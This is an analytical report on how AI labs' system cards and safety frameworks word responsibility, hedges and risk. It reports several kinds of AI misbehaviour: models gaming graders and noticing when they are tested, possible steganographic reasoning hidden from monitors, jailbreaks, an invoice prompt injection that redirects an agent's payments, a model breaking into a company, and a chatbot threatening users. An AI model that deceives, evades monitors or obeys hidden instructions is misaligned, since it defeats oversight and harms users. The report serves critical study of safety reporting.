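The abstracts mention AI 2,050 times, students 1,385 times, institutions 545 times, educators 389 times, and providers or developers 25 times. The software linked AI to 447 verbs, of which 352 were verbs of action and none were verbs of responsibility. Only one sentence in the corpus connects AI with accountability, and it is a denial that AI is accountable. "Responsible AI" and its variant "responsible GenAI" appear 83 times, but "responsible" describes the technology, and the phrase doesn't specify who has to do what.

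The software also found 800 passives, 780 of which name no agent, and 1,152 nominalisations to do with responsibility (about three per abstract), such as "governance" and "verification". Poudyal separately extracted 166 expressions of duty, such as "must" and "responsible for", and coded who was supposed to carry out each duty. In 33 cases the wording was impersonal or left this unspecified, and in two it named a provider or developer.

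Poudyal describes the grammar counts as "diagnostic indicators, not perfect annotations". The rules can't link a pronoun to the person it refers to or detect negation, and nobody else coded the material. There was also no comparison corpus to show whether 780 agentless passives out of 800 is unusual. That proportion may be normal, since English passives usually omit the agent, and writers often choose them for that reason.

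The 25 mentions of developers are more informative. Companies decide how a model behaves and who may use it, but these abstracts mostly present those decisions as features of "AI". However, a researcher writing about essay marking has less reason to mention developers than to mention students.

The abstracts aren't lab documents, and the rules would need changing before anyone applied them to a system card. In a card the developer is "we", so an analyst who searched only for company names would miss all nine company clauses in the Astra passage. Analysts of system cards can still be as open about procedure as Poudyal, who published the word lists and scripts with the article and kept the cases that went against expectation, including eleven in which an AI system did the verifying.

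### When a missing actor matters

Poudyal advises researchers to favour the active voice but uses the passive in the paper's methods section ("all text was normalized and tokenized"). The paper has one author, so the passive doesn't obscure who did the work. Passives are common in scientific prose, and system cards are partly scientific reports.

*Whorf's Children* (Stubbs, 1997) lists several innocent reasons for an agentless passive. The actor may be irrelevant, obvious from background knowledge or already mentioned, or the writer may just want a shorter sentence. Stubbs was criticising critical discourse analysis, which studies how texts express and maintain power. Its practitioners agreed that no grammatical form has a fixed political meaning, yet they interpreted particular passives as concealment. Stubbs concluded that they brought this interpretation to the text themselves. He also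 objected that they rarely compared a text with any norm, so they couldn't show that its wording was unusual.

In *The Language of Critical Discourse Analysis*, the social psychologist Michael Billig (2008) found that leading analysts used the passives and nominalisations they warned against. Norman Fairclough, for example, wrote that both forms "allow the agent of a clause to be deleted", without saying who deletes it. The word "nominalisation" is itself a nominalisation, and Billig argued that analysts use it loosely for several processes.

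Some of the distinctions he drew are useful for reading a system card. "Deployment" is a long-established dictionary word, so a lab that uses it hasn't necessarily converted a fuller sentence to hide something. A writer may also describe an action in full and then refer back to it with a noun, which hides nothing. But if a lab names the actor in one document and replaces that clause with a noun in a later one, the later document omits information, and an analyst can show exactly what was lost.

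Billig didn't think the analysts' failure to meet their own standard disproved it. Changing "Police attack protestors" to "An attack on protestors occurred" does lose information, because readers can't tell from the second sentence alone that the police did it. Readers of a system card, however, can look for the actor in the rest of the card.

An analyst can meet both criticisms by asking, for each missing actor, whether a reader can identify the actor from the document and whether it matters who it was. It matters if the answer would change who had a duty to prevent a harm, who has to account for it, or what would stop it from happening again. A missing actor should count as a finding only if the reader can't identify it and its identity matters.

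Most of the passives in the Astra card are harmless by this test. OpenAI writes that some evaluations "were deliberately created to be difficult", but the reader knows who created them because OpenAI has just written "we introduced these Production Benchmarks". OpenAI also doesn't say who caused the "misconfiguration" in the health tests, but it was correcting its own results, and naming an engineer wouldn't help anyone, though describing the error might.

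The example in which a framework "requires" safeguards is harder to judge. The word "our" identifies the framework as OpenAI's, and anyone can look up which bodies apply it. But "requires" can make the framework sound like an outside rule, even though OpenAI wrote it and can rewrite it.

For the paused workloads, the test gives different results depending on the reader. It is easy to tell that OpenAI paused them, since they were its own jobs, but not who inside the company did so. It could have been the "humans who can stop workloads", an automatic block, or the teams running the jobs. A customer doesn't need to know which, but the omission would matter to a regulator who wants to find out whether anyone at OpenAI can stop a job against the wishes of the team running it. An analyst should therefore state which reader the test is for.

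The same test works on clauses with no passive verb. In the card's summary, OpenAI credits Astra's better alignment to improvements ranging from its training data to its grading. When it reports that monitorability "has decreased", it gives no cause and says it is still investigating. Readers know who trained the model but can't tell which training decision made its reasoning less revealing, which would matter to anyone trying to prevent the same thing in the next model. OpenAI may not know either, in which case it could state that in the card.

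The test depends on judgement, and a hostile analyst could decide that every missing actor matters. One protection is to list questions about the important decisions before reading, such as who set the conditions of a test, who switched off a safeguard, who approved the release and who could have halted it. Two coders can then judge separately whether the document identifies each actor. To meet Stubbs's demand for a norm, they can do the same for passages in which the lab reports a success. If the lab omits actors equally often in both, the omissions are probably just its usual style.

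### Psychological words for models

When a model is the grammatical subject, the verb often comes from psychology, such as "guess", "learn" or "decide". *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that such words lead organisations to govern the wrong kind of thing. Lasser-Chere is a developmental psychologist, and the other two work at the software company Redpanda.

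The paper argues that a psychological word carries assumptions from its original use. Saying that a person is "learning" implies that they persist over time and that experience changes them. The paper accepts the word for training, which does change a model's weights. But the weights are usually fixed after release, so a manager who believes that an agent is "learning from its interactions" may trust it more and more, as they would an employee gaining experience. And if people say that the agent "decided", they may not ask who configured it, an effect the paper calls "institutional responsibility laundering".

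As a remedy, the paper proposes six questions to ask about any document on AI agents, including whether the document treats higher capability as a sign of greater trustworthiness and whether it fails to name a person accountable for every output. The paper also suggests replacement terms, such as "output selection" for "decision" and "retrieved context" for "memory". It concedes that its own terms carry assumptions too, and that "behavioral dispositions", for example, comes from behaviourist psychology.

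The paper opens with the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in February 2023 professed love for a journalist and threatened users. Microsoft said that long conversations could leave the model "confused", and it limited their length. The paper argues that this word drew attention to managing a troubled person and away from technical measures such as output filters. It acknowledges that it cannot show that different wording would have led to different engineering. It also grants that shortening conversations was defensible under either description. These concessions remove most of the example's force, because Microsoft made a sensible fix while using the supposedly misleading word.

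Their main example, a reading of the EU's AI Act, has a similar weakness. They object that the law describes AI systems as "purposefully" using manipulative techniques, as if software had intentions. But the article they cite prohibits selling such systems or putting them to use, which only people and companies can do.

Defenders of psychological words can reply that such words are often the shortest accurate description. Some evidence comes from a project that tried to remove them. The website xmousia, which also published the Gemini analysis of Anthropic's Claude 4 card, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite passages from the later Claude Opus 4.8 card in mechanical language. The output, *Deconstruct* (2026), is machine-written and has no authority of its own, but readers can compare its sentences with the originals.

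Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 "speculated about how to satisfy a grader" in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. In Gemini's rewrite, which used 40 words instead of Anthropic's 20, the model's outputs "were optimized" for the predicted scoring. Gemini judged that the rewrite still described the same phenomenon. The exercise was meant partly to expose missing actors, but Gemini replaced a clause that named the actor with a passive that named none.

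Another of Gemini's rewrites was less accurate than the original. Anthropic described a test in which the model is given a password and instructed never to reveal it. Gemini replaced the instruction with "strict negative weights" against producing the password, although the original doesn't mention weights. The phrase sounds more exact than "instructed" but describes a different procedure.

Gemini did better at rewriting Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.8 "appears broadly content" with its circumstances. In Gemini's version, automated graders had scored the model's answers as neutral to positive. If that describes the test accurately, Gemini's sentence is better because it reports what Anthropic measured without suggesting a feeling that the scores can't establish. Anthropic did hedge the claim with "appears", and elsewhere in the card it expressed uncertainty about Claude's moral status.

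An outsider could check whether a model "speculated" about a grader by reading its written reasoning, but no similar test exists for whether it is "content". OpenAI gave one of its own terms a checkable definition six days after releasing Astra, when it revised the card's section on "metagaming". It defined metagaming as a model reasoning, in its written chain of thought, about how it "will be graded, rewarded, or monitored" instead of attending only to the task, and stressed that it was measuring only what the model wrote down. Labs can keep using psychological words like "reasons" if they define them this way, because two people with the same transcripts and definition could code the transcripts and compare their results.

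Changing the verb does little to settle who is responsible. "The agent generated commands that deleted the files" and "the agent decided to delete the files" have the same subject, and neither identifies who gave the agent access. Poudyal's counts suggest that leaving people out is the larger problem, at least in that corpus. Researchers made AI the subject of hundreds of active verbs without ever calling it responsible, but they hardly mentioned the companies that build it. Experiments would be needed to show whether such wording changes whom readers blame. In the meantime, a lab can keep "decided" and also state its own part: "We gave the agent permission to delete files, and it decided to delete these."

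## Reading hedges and statements of uncertainty

A clause can identify its actor and still leave it unclear how much that actor is claiming. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI, the company behind the Grok models, wrote "we believe that Grok 4 Fast overall presents a low risk" of malicious use and loss of control. A coder would mark the first clause "company named". But "we believe" and "overall" both weaken the claim, and neither shows how sure xAI was or where it might be wrong.

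The linguist Ken Hyland, who studied hedges in biology articles in the 1990s, defined hedging as wording that shows writers either aren't fully committed to a statement or prefer not to put it categorically. He found that scientists hedge for several reasons. They may want to be accurate about a degree ("partly") or about their own certainty ("probably"). They may want protection in case they are wrong, and then they often leave themselves out of the sentence, as in "the results suggest". They may also want to leave readers room to disagree, which is one use of "we believe". Hyland stressed that a single hedge can serve more than one of these purposes, so an analyst can't assign each hedge a fixed purpose.

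### The hedges in system cards

Hedges can be sorted by what they limit. Probability words such as "may" and "might" limit how likely something is, and degree words limit how much of it there is. OpenAI used both when it wrote that the risk of GPT-6 Astra evading its monitors "may largely be bounded" to tasks that need little reasoning. Degree words can be very vague. For example, xAI reported that its safeguards for Grok 4 Fast curtail "a majority of the risk", which could mean 51% or 99%.

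People also drop degree words when they quote only the label on a scorecard. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o. OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion because its written arguments "marginally" crossed the threshold from low risk, while its spoken ones stayed below it.

Extra hedges convey a writer's attitude more than they add information. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) mentions "speculation" that a superintelligent system "hypothetically might escape the control of its developers". "Might" would have been enough, and the extra words suggest that xAI doubts the scenario. Yet in the same passage xAI reports that it measures tendencies, such as deception, that could make a loss of control worse, so the number of hedges is a poor guide to what a company does about a risk.

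"We believe" shows whose opinion a claim is but not how strongly they hold it, so readers have to judge the claim largely by what follows. OpenAI used the phrase when it attributed Astra's high refusal rates to the effectiveness of its training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It then described a check on that belief, in which half the test prompts came from an automated attacker that had not been used in the training.

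Other hedges limit what a test can show, because its results may understate or overstate the risk. As Samadi recounts, OpenAI warned in its o1 card that its tests gave only a lower bound on the risk, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more ability. In the Astra card, OpenAI warned that its error rates come from deliberately difficult conversations and don't represent normal traffic. Ordinary users should therefore see fewer failures than the scores suggest. In the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from weapons "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data" and explains that it uses them to decide which scenarios to study first.

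The remaining two kinds of hedge are appeals to absent evidence ("we have not seen") and admissions that a lab "cannot rule out" a danger. A lab that runs a small test and finds nothing can truthfully write either one, even though they sound like opposites. The choice of wording suggests whether readers should assume safety until somebody finds a problem or danger until somebody rules it out.

### When a test finds nothing

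Suppose a lab gives an agent 100 tasks and it never deletes a file that it should have kept. If the agent's true failure rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent wrongly deletes files in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Yet the same agent would wrongly delete files about 1,000 times in a million tasks. A failure rate of 10% would almost certainly have shown up in the 100 runs. The clean result is therefore strong evidence against frequent failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.

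Statisticians often find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result by setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p. The answer is about 3/n, which they call the rule of three. After 100 runs with no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no failures.

"No failures" is hard to interpret without the number of runs. In its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI, now trading as SpaceXAI, reports that the model complied with 0.00% of forbidden requests in the child safety test, but not how many conversations it tested. If it tested 50, the true rate could be as high as 6%, and if it tested 5,000, the limit would be about 0.06%.

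The formula also assumes that the test resembles real use and that the graders catch every failure. If the graders miss half of the failures, the chance of a clean result in those 3,000 runs rises from 5% to 22%. If the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better there, more runs of the same test won't show how it behaves elsewhere.

OpenAI wrote of Astra, "We have not seen evidence of steganographic CoT reasoning", meaning that it hasn't caught the model hiding its real reasoning inside ordinary-looking text in its chain of thought. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the search was to detect hidden reasoning if it was there. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model hides its reasoning, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would detect hidden reasoning nine times in ten, finding nothing should lower the researcher's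 estimate to about 2%. If it would detect hidden reasoning one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

OpenAI bases its conclusion that the risk "may largely be bounded" on a search that found nothing, but doesn't say in its summary how likely the search was to find hidden messages if there were any. A lab could measure this by training a model to hide messages and counting how many the search catches. Readers could then judge whether finding nothing is good evidence that there was nothing to find.

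### Three questions to ask

Three questions help to separate a useful hedge from an empty one:

1. Does the lab identify a particular gap in its evidence?
2. Does it identify who judged the gap acceptable?
3. Does it do anything differently because of the gap?

A general statement that testing has limits is always true, so readers learn nothing from it about the model in question. If a card names a specific gap, they can look for it in the next card. It also matters who judged the gap acceptable. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* states in its main finding that "our preparedness results" "assess" the model's release as presenting "acceptable levels of residual risks". The results may show how large a risk is, but people at Meta decided that it was acceptable. The hardest question for a lab to answer well is what it did about the uncertainty, because acting on it takes time,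 costs money or drives away customers.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the clearest case of stated uncertainty affecting a lab's decision. Under the company's policy, a model that could substantially help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). As Samadi describes the card, Anthropic used a rule-in threshold and a rule-out threshold, and results between the two were inconclusive. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had definitively crossed the threshold for ASL-3, but it could not rule this out, so it released the model with the ASL-3 protections.

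Anthropic specified that it was uncertain whether the model could give a defined kind of help with weapons, and it applied protections that a clear negative result would have made unnecessary. It was less precise about who made the judgement, which it presented as the company's own. In the later card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, as Samadi notes, Anthropic attributes the determination that ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

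A good result on the three questions shows that the uncertainty made a difference, but not that the protections were strong enough. A sceptic could add that a warning about a model's dangerous abilities also advertises how capable it is, but Anthropic wouldn't have had to put the stricter protections in place just to advertise the model.

Anthropic has also treated uncertainty as a reason not to assign a higher level. In its 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it considered whether the model could run deceptive influence campaigns almost without human help. The model did well in the tests, but nobody had established how effective it would be against real people, so Anthropic did not believe that the model had "conclusively surpassed" the relevant threshold. Anthropic was candid about its uncertainty in both this case and the weapons case, but in the weapons case uncertainty was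 enough to apply the higher level. The two decisions don't contradict each other, because the policies behind them differ.

Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* closely parallels the Opus 4 case. It says that tests without safeguards "could not rule out" high risk in chemistry and biology. Meta responded to this uncertainty by using safeguards it had already validated for an earlier model, without adding new ones. It says these safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", and they may be sufficient if the two models are similar.

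The hedge, however, applies only to the model before safeguards. The summary states flatly that the safeguards reduce the risk. A reader should ask how sure Meta is of that, because the conclusion depends on it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) makes the step from safeguards to decision explicit ("we therefore release Muse Spark 1.1") and lists the two teams that wrote it, so readers at least know who assessed the risk.

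### What OpenAI added to the Astra card

When OpenAI released the Astra card, it claimed that the model was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It revised the card's alignment section on September 9, 2026. According to the change log, OpenAI clarified which tests it had built after training and how its honeypot test, which offers a model a tempting chance to misbehave, related to training and to the Hugging Face incident. These details matter because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI also added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

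That sentence alone would be true of testing in general. OpenAI made it more specific by telling readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the signs that the model detected when it was being tested, and the limits of its monitoring. Readers can follow up each of these gaps in the card.

The log entry is weaker on the other two questions. It doesn't identify anyone who considered these gaps and decided that the model should stay on the market, and it doesn't mention any resulting change in how OpenAI tests, monitors or sells Astra. OpenAI had already added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of Astra with tools, so it may have thought the revision required nothing more, but it could have written that in the log. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. These agents are the kind of new setting the caveat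 is about, so a careful reader would check whether the appendix reports tests of the agents themselves.

Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI did act on a hedge, strengthening its internal safeguards when it judged that Astra "might reach the Critical level". This short hedge is better by the three questions than the longer, more thoughtful one in the change log.

### A hedge that fails

The Grok 4.6 card, from August 2026, contains a hedge that does badly on all three questions. SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scores below its safety thresholds on knowledge that could serve both legitimate research and weapons work, "indicating limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". Uplift is the extra help a person gets from the model. SpaceXAI has since released a successor, and *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes its safeguards as the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date".

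"Limited" doesn't identify a gap in the evidence, and the reader can't tell what the limit is. The card reports 67.4% accuracy on a virology troubleshooting test, up from 65.5% for Grok 4.5, but readers have to consult the company's safety framework for the threshold. The claim also covers only people who already have training. People without it might gain more from the model, or might still lack the practical skill to use what they learned, but SpaceXAI doesn't address them in the sentence.

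The sentence doesn't name a person or body that made the judgement. Its subject is the model, which "scores", and "indicating" refers to those scores. SpaceXAI also doesn't connect the judgement to any action. It has safeguards against weapons requests, including input filters, and it reports that the model refused every dangerous biology and chemistry query in two internal tests. But it describes the safeguards as standing features of its products, and readers can't tell whether a finding of more than "limited" uplift would have changed them.

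The section on jailbreaks has a similar sentence: "Residual failures are treated as cases for ongoing monitoring and patching". This one does mention an action, but in one of the jailbreak tests in the table below it, the share of attacks that got forbidden help rose from 1.5% with Grok 4.5 to 3.9%. SpaceXAI doesn't comment on the rise or state what rate would call for more than routine patching.

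The company tested the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry with the production safeguards switched off, which is the more demanding way to measure what a model can do. The results may well justify "limited", but readers have to take the step from the results to that conclusion on trust.

### Mapping the arguments in the GPT-5 card

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called that step the warrant, the reason that an argument's grounds support its claim. In the Grok sentence, the claim is that the model gives trained people little help, and the grounds are its test scores. The warrant would be that people get little practical help from a model that scores below the thresholds, but SpaceXAI doesn't argue for this in the sentence.

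*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of Toulmin's model to map the whole GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025 and which has about 60 pages. Two annotators, one with experience in AI safety and one in machine learning, marked every statement about something the system could or couldn't do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced. They settled the list with a third expert in about ten hours of meetings over three weeks. They then asked what requirement each claim was meant to satisfy, and merged similar requirements. They ended up with 74 claims and 22 requirements, which OpenAI had not set out as a list.

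Of the 74 claims, 29 concerned chemical and biological weapons. The requirements that GPT-5 be fair and work in many languages had only one piece of evidence each. For fairness, OpenAI gave the results of a single bias benchmark without defining fairness. On emotional dependency, where users become unhealthily attached to a chatbot, the researchers found a statement that OpenAI would continue its research, but no evidence about how the model behaved. Later that month, a wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life.

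Khuu and colleagues drew the card's arguments as diagrams, with evidence at the bottom and the conclusion at the top, and found differences that its headings hid. OpenAI discusses chemical and biological risks together, but the diagrams showed several lines of argument about biology and, for chemistry, only one assessment against a threshold, plus the safeguards. Half of all the evidence on weapons concerned safeguards, so the case would be much weaker if those failed. Some of the people behind the evidence were also hard to identify. For example, one test relied on "12 independent PhD experts", and OpenAI didn't name them or explain why it hadn't.

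The method has its own weaknesses. Because the requirements are implicit, the researchers had to write them, and some of the wording is questionable. One requirement is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks self-improvement as a source of severe harm. Another is that the model should have "little to no" ability in chemical and biological weapons. Safeguards restrict what users can get from a model without making it less able, so half of the evidence the researchers list doesn't support the requirement as they worded it. They also studied only one card and accept that the results can't be extended to others, though they had found similar problems in an earlier look at three more.

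Their diagrams also leave out the qualifier, the part of Toulmin's model that matters most for reading hedges. Hedges are qualifiers, words such as "probably" or "presumably" that show how strongly the arguer makes a claim. The diagrams only have boxes for conclusions, strategies and evidence, so "GPT-5 is fair" appears as a flat statement, however cautiously OpenAI worded it. An analyst who adds the qualifier to each claim can check whether the lab hedges most on the claims with the weakest support.

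### Honest doubt or protection from blame

Labs' heavy hedging has two common explanations. One is that the evidence is weak and the writers are honest about it. Samadi takes this view of the o1 card, arguing that its caveats limit the safety claim to what OpenAI measured. The other is that hedges protect the company. If Grok 4 Fast had turned out to be dangerous, xAI's "we believe" statement would still have been true as long as xAI believed it.

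American securities law makes a similar distinction. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a company's share registration documents isn't a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. But the company can still be liable if it misled investors by leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion. Although a system card isn't a share registration, the distinction carries over to its opinions, which are fair if readers can see what they are based on.

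Both explanations can be true of the same sentence, as Hyland's work suggests, so an analyst can't choose between them from the wording alone. The analyst could instead take 100 hedged and 100 unhedged safety claims and check a year later how many the lab had corrected or outside testers had contradicted. If 20 of the hedged claims had failed and only 5 of the unhedged ones, the hedges marked real doubt. If the two groups had failed equally often, the hedges didn't help readers judge which claims to doubt, and habit or self-protection would be the better explanation.

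Change logs already provide a little of this evidence. Five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI corrected its results on four tests, including those for self-harm and honesty. The current card gives those scores as percentages with no margin of error. OpenAI included 95% confidence intervals with Astra's results on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Other people can check these hedges, because about 95 in 100 such intervals should contain the true value.

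Looking at which claims a lab hedges is less useful. In the Astra card, OpenAI states the bad news flatly (monitorability "has decreased") and hedges the reassurance ("may largely be bounded"). That counts against the suspicion that the lab uses hedges to play down bad news. But the hedged reassurance could come from an honest writer with thin evidence or from a lawyer worried about being held to the claim.

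The labs' internal records would be the best evidence of whether a hedge reflects what the lab knew. If a safety team had put the chance of a dangerous capability at 40% and the published card said only that the lab "cannot rule out" the capability, the lab knew more than it told its readers. The vague wording might accurately reflect what the team knew if it had never arrived at a number.

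## Finding where the risk is said to lie

A lab can name itself as the actor and admit its doubts frankly, yet still draw attention away from its own choices by placing the risk elsewhere. Misuse framing places the risk in what users or attackers do with a model. Model-property framing places it in the model's capabilities or tendencies, and company-decision framing places it in the lab's choices about training, testing, safeguards or release.

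Suppose a lab sells an agent that reads a small firm's post and pays its bills. Fraudsters discover that they can hide instructions in an invoice, in white text on a white page, and the agent will send them the money. The lab could describe this hazard in three ways:

| Framing | Sentence | Who has to act | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | "Criminals may hide instructions in invoices to redirect payments." | Police, banks and customers | Prosecution, account bans, warnings |
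| Model property | "The agent sometimes follows instructions hidden in invoices." | Engineers who train the model | More training, better tests |
| Company decision | "We let the agent pay bills without asking the customer, although it obeyed hidden instructions in 4 of 100 test invoices." | The lab's managers | A confirmation step, a later release, compensation |

All three sentences are true, and a good account of the hazard would include all of them. A customer who reads only the first will think about crime and won't ask why the agent can pay without confirmation, because they don't know the lab had a choice.

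Framing is separate from grammar. In the post launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic wrote, "Without safeguards, Fable 5's capabilities in areas like cybersecurity could be misused". The clause is an agentless passive because it leaves out who would misuse the model. Its main framing is misuse, but "capabilities" are a property of the model, and "without safeguards" refers to something Anthropic controls. The next sentence begins "We've therefore launched the model with safeguards", so the argument moves from misuse to a company decision. Coding by claim rather than by sentence keeps that argument together. When a passage mixes framings, the analyst can ask what would have to change to prevent the harm, and code the change that the passage calls for.

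### The causes behind the last step

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, asked a similar question about the usual division of AI risks into accidents and misuse. They used "misuse" for people using AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, and "accidents" for AI systems behaving in unintended ways. People who think about misuse look for ways to change a malicious person's motives or access, while people who think about accidents want a more careful or competent engineer. Both groups focus on the last step before the harm and assume the harm would have been much less likely if one person had behaved differently.

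The article's main example is a crash in early 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit.

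The model-property framing, "the vision system failed," was wrong, and the company-decision framing, "engineers switched off the brake," was right. Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced the engineers' decision to competition and career pressure. They called such causes structural and compared them to the conditions that make a slope steep enough for an avalanche.

Harm can also have structural causes, which the terms "accident" and "misuse" don't cover, because the system works as intended and nobody misuses it. For example, if AI allowed one nuclear power to track another's missile submarines, the second might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis.

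Structural explanations of risk can excuse everybody. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that "accident" can imply more blame than "structural". People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Another commenter placed negligence between accident and misuse, since a negligent company doesn't intend harm but fails to take proper care.

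Negligence is easiest to see when risk is attributed to a company's decisions, and the Uber case shows that this framing is compatible with a structural one. The engineers switched off the brake, and competition helps explain why. A court needs to know that they switched it off to decide who is liable. A regulator who wants to stop other companies from doing the same also needs to know about the competition.

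### How the labs divide up risk

The table below compares the headings in five labs' documents. Three of the documents have not appeared earlier in this report: Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the June 2026 version of xAI's safety framework, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The last row is from the International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

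| Document | Its risk categories | Where they locate the risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyber offense; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Mostly kinds of harm, whoever causes them |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated R&D in key domains; non-novel and novel chemical or biological weapons | The model's behaviour and abilities; for weapons, the people it could help |
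| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Misuse (CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation); machine learning R&D; misalignment | Users or attackers; the model's abilities; its tendencies |
| Meta, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Mostly kinds of harm, whoever causes them |
| xAI, December 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Users or attackers; the model |
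| xAI, June 2026 | Offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation, among others | "Pathways" to harm, which may overlap |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use; malfunctions; systemic risks | People; AI systems; effects on society |

None of the categories covers the lab's own decisions, for an innocent reason. Labs use the categories to decide what to test a model for, and a model can't be tested for a bad release decision. Labs discuss their decisions elsewhere, as OpenAI's framework does in a later chapter called "Allocation of responsibility for risk management". But separating these decisions from the risk categories presents the company as the manager of the risk rather than one of its sources.

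Between December 2025 and June 2026, xAI replaced two risk categories based on who or what does the harm with several based mainly on the kind of harm. Regulation is a likelier explanation for this than a change of mind about responsibility. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are expected to assess CBRN risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI uses the same four headings, and xAI cites the code in its June framework. An analyst should check whether a lab took its categories from a regulator before drawing conclusions about the lab. The code also lists the way a company releases a model among the possible sources of risk, so a lab could follow the code and still include its own decisions.

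Categories based on the kind of harm don't specify who causes it. "Cyber offense" could mean a criminal using a chatbot or a model breaking into a company that nobody told it to attack, as happened in July 2026. The International AI Safety Report puts cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, so its "cyberattacks" heading covers the July breach only if malicious intent isn't required. Its third category, systemic risks, includes effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, which covers part of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add. It has no category for the commercial pressures that lead companies to take risks.

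The definition of a risk category can involve human decisions that its heading doesn't mention. Anthropic's first category covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to many "sensitive assets". Somebody has to decide to rely on a system and give it that access. The definition also covers systems directed towards harm "either deliberately or inadvertently", so a person could be steering the misaligned system.

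### One score for two kinds of failure

Anthropic combined misuse and model properties more directly in one test result. At the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that Mythos 5 showed a low level of "misaligned behavior", similar to the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. It said the measure includes deception by the model and "cooperation with misuse of the model by a user".

A combined score can hide whether the risk comes from the model or from its users. In an invented example, a tester runs each of two models through 100 conversations with honest users and 100 with malicious ones. Model A deceives 8 of the honest users and refuses every malicious request. Model B never deceives anyone but helps 8 of the malicious users. Each model fails in 8 of 200 conversations, or 4%. The lab could make Model B much safer by selling it only to customers it has vetted, but vetting would not make Model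 A safer, because the users it deceives are the ones who would pass.

Anthropic has a good reason to count both failures as misalignment. A lab can train a model to refuse harmful requests, so a model that agrees to them has a fault its developer can correct. Counting the failure against the model also stops the company from dismissing it as the user's fault, and in that respect Anthropic accepts more responsibility than it would if it treated the failure purely as misuse. The only problem is that the total combines the two failures. Separate results for deception and for cooperation with misuse are better for comparing two models, where a lab provides them, and Anthropic's post refers readers to the system card for more detail.

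### One model with different levels of access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so any difference in risk between them comes from how Anthropic releases them. In Fable, which anyone can use, classifiers redirect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, although the tests didn't include attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos and first released it to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards in place.

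Anthropic wrote in the same post that "Mythos-class models have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". This wording treats risk as a property of the model, which is accurate about the weights. But it leaves out who gets access and what the filters block, both of which Anthropic decides. Those decisions are why a stranger with Fable is less dangerous to a hospital's computers than the same stranger would be with Mythos.

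Anthropic was open about one of these decisions. It wrote, "Our priority was to safely release Fable as soon as we could", and acknowledged that this meant using safeguards broad enough to catch harmless requests. Readers can see this tradeoff and disagree with it.

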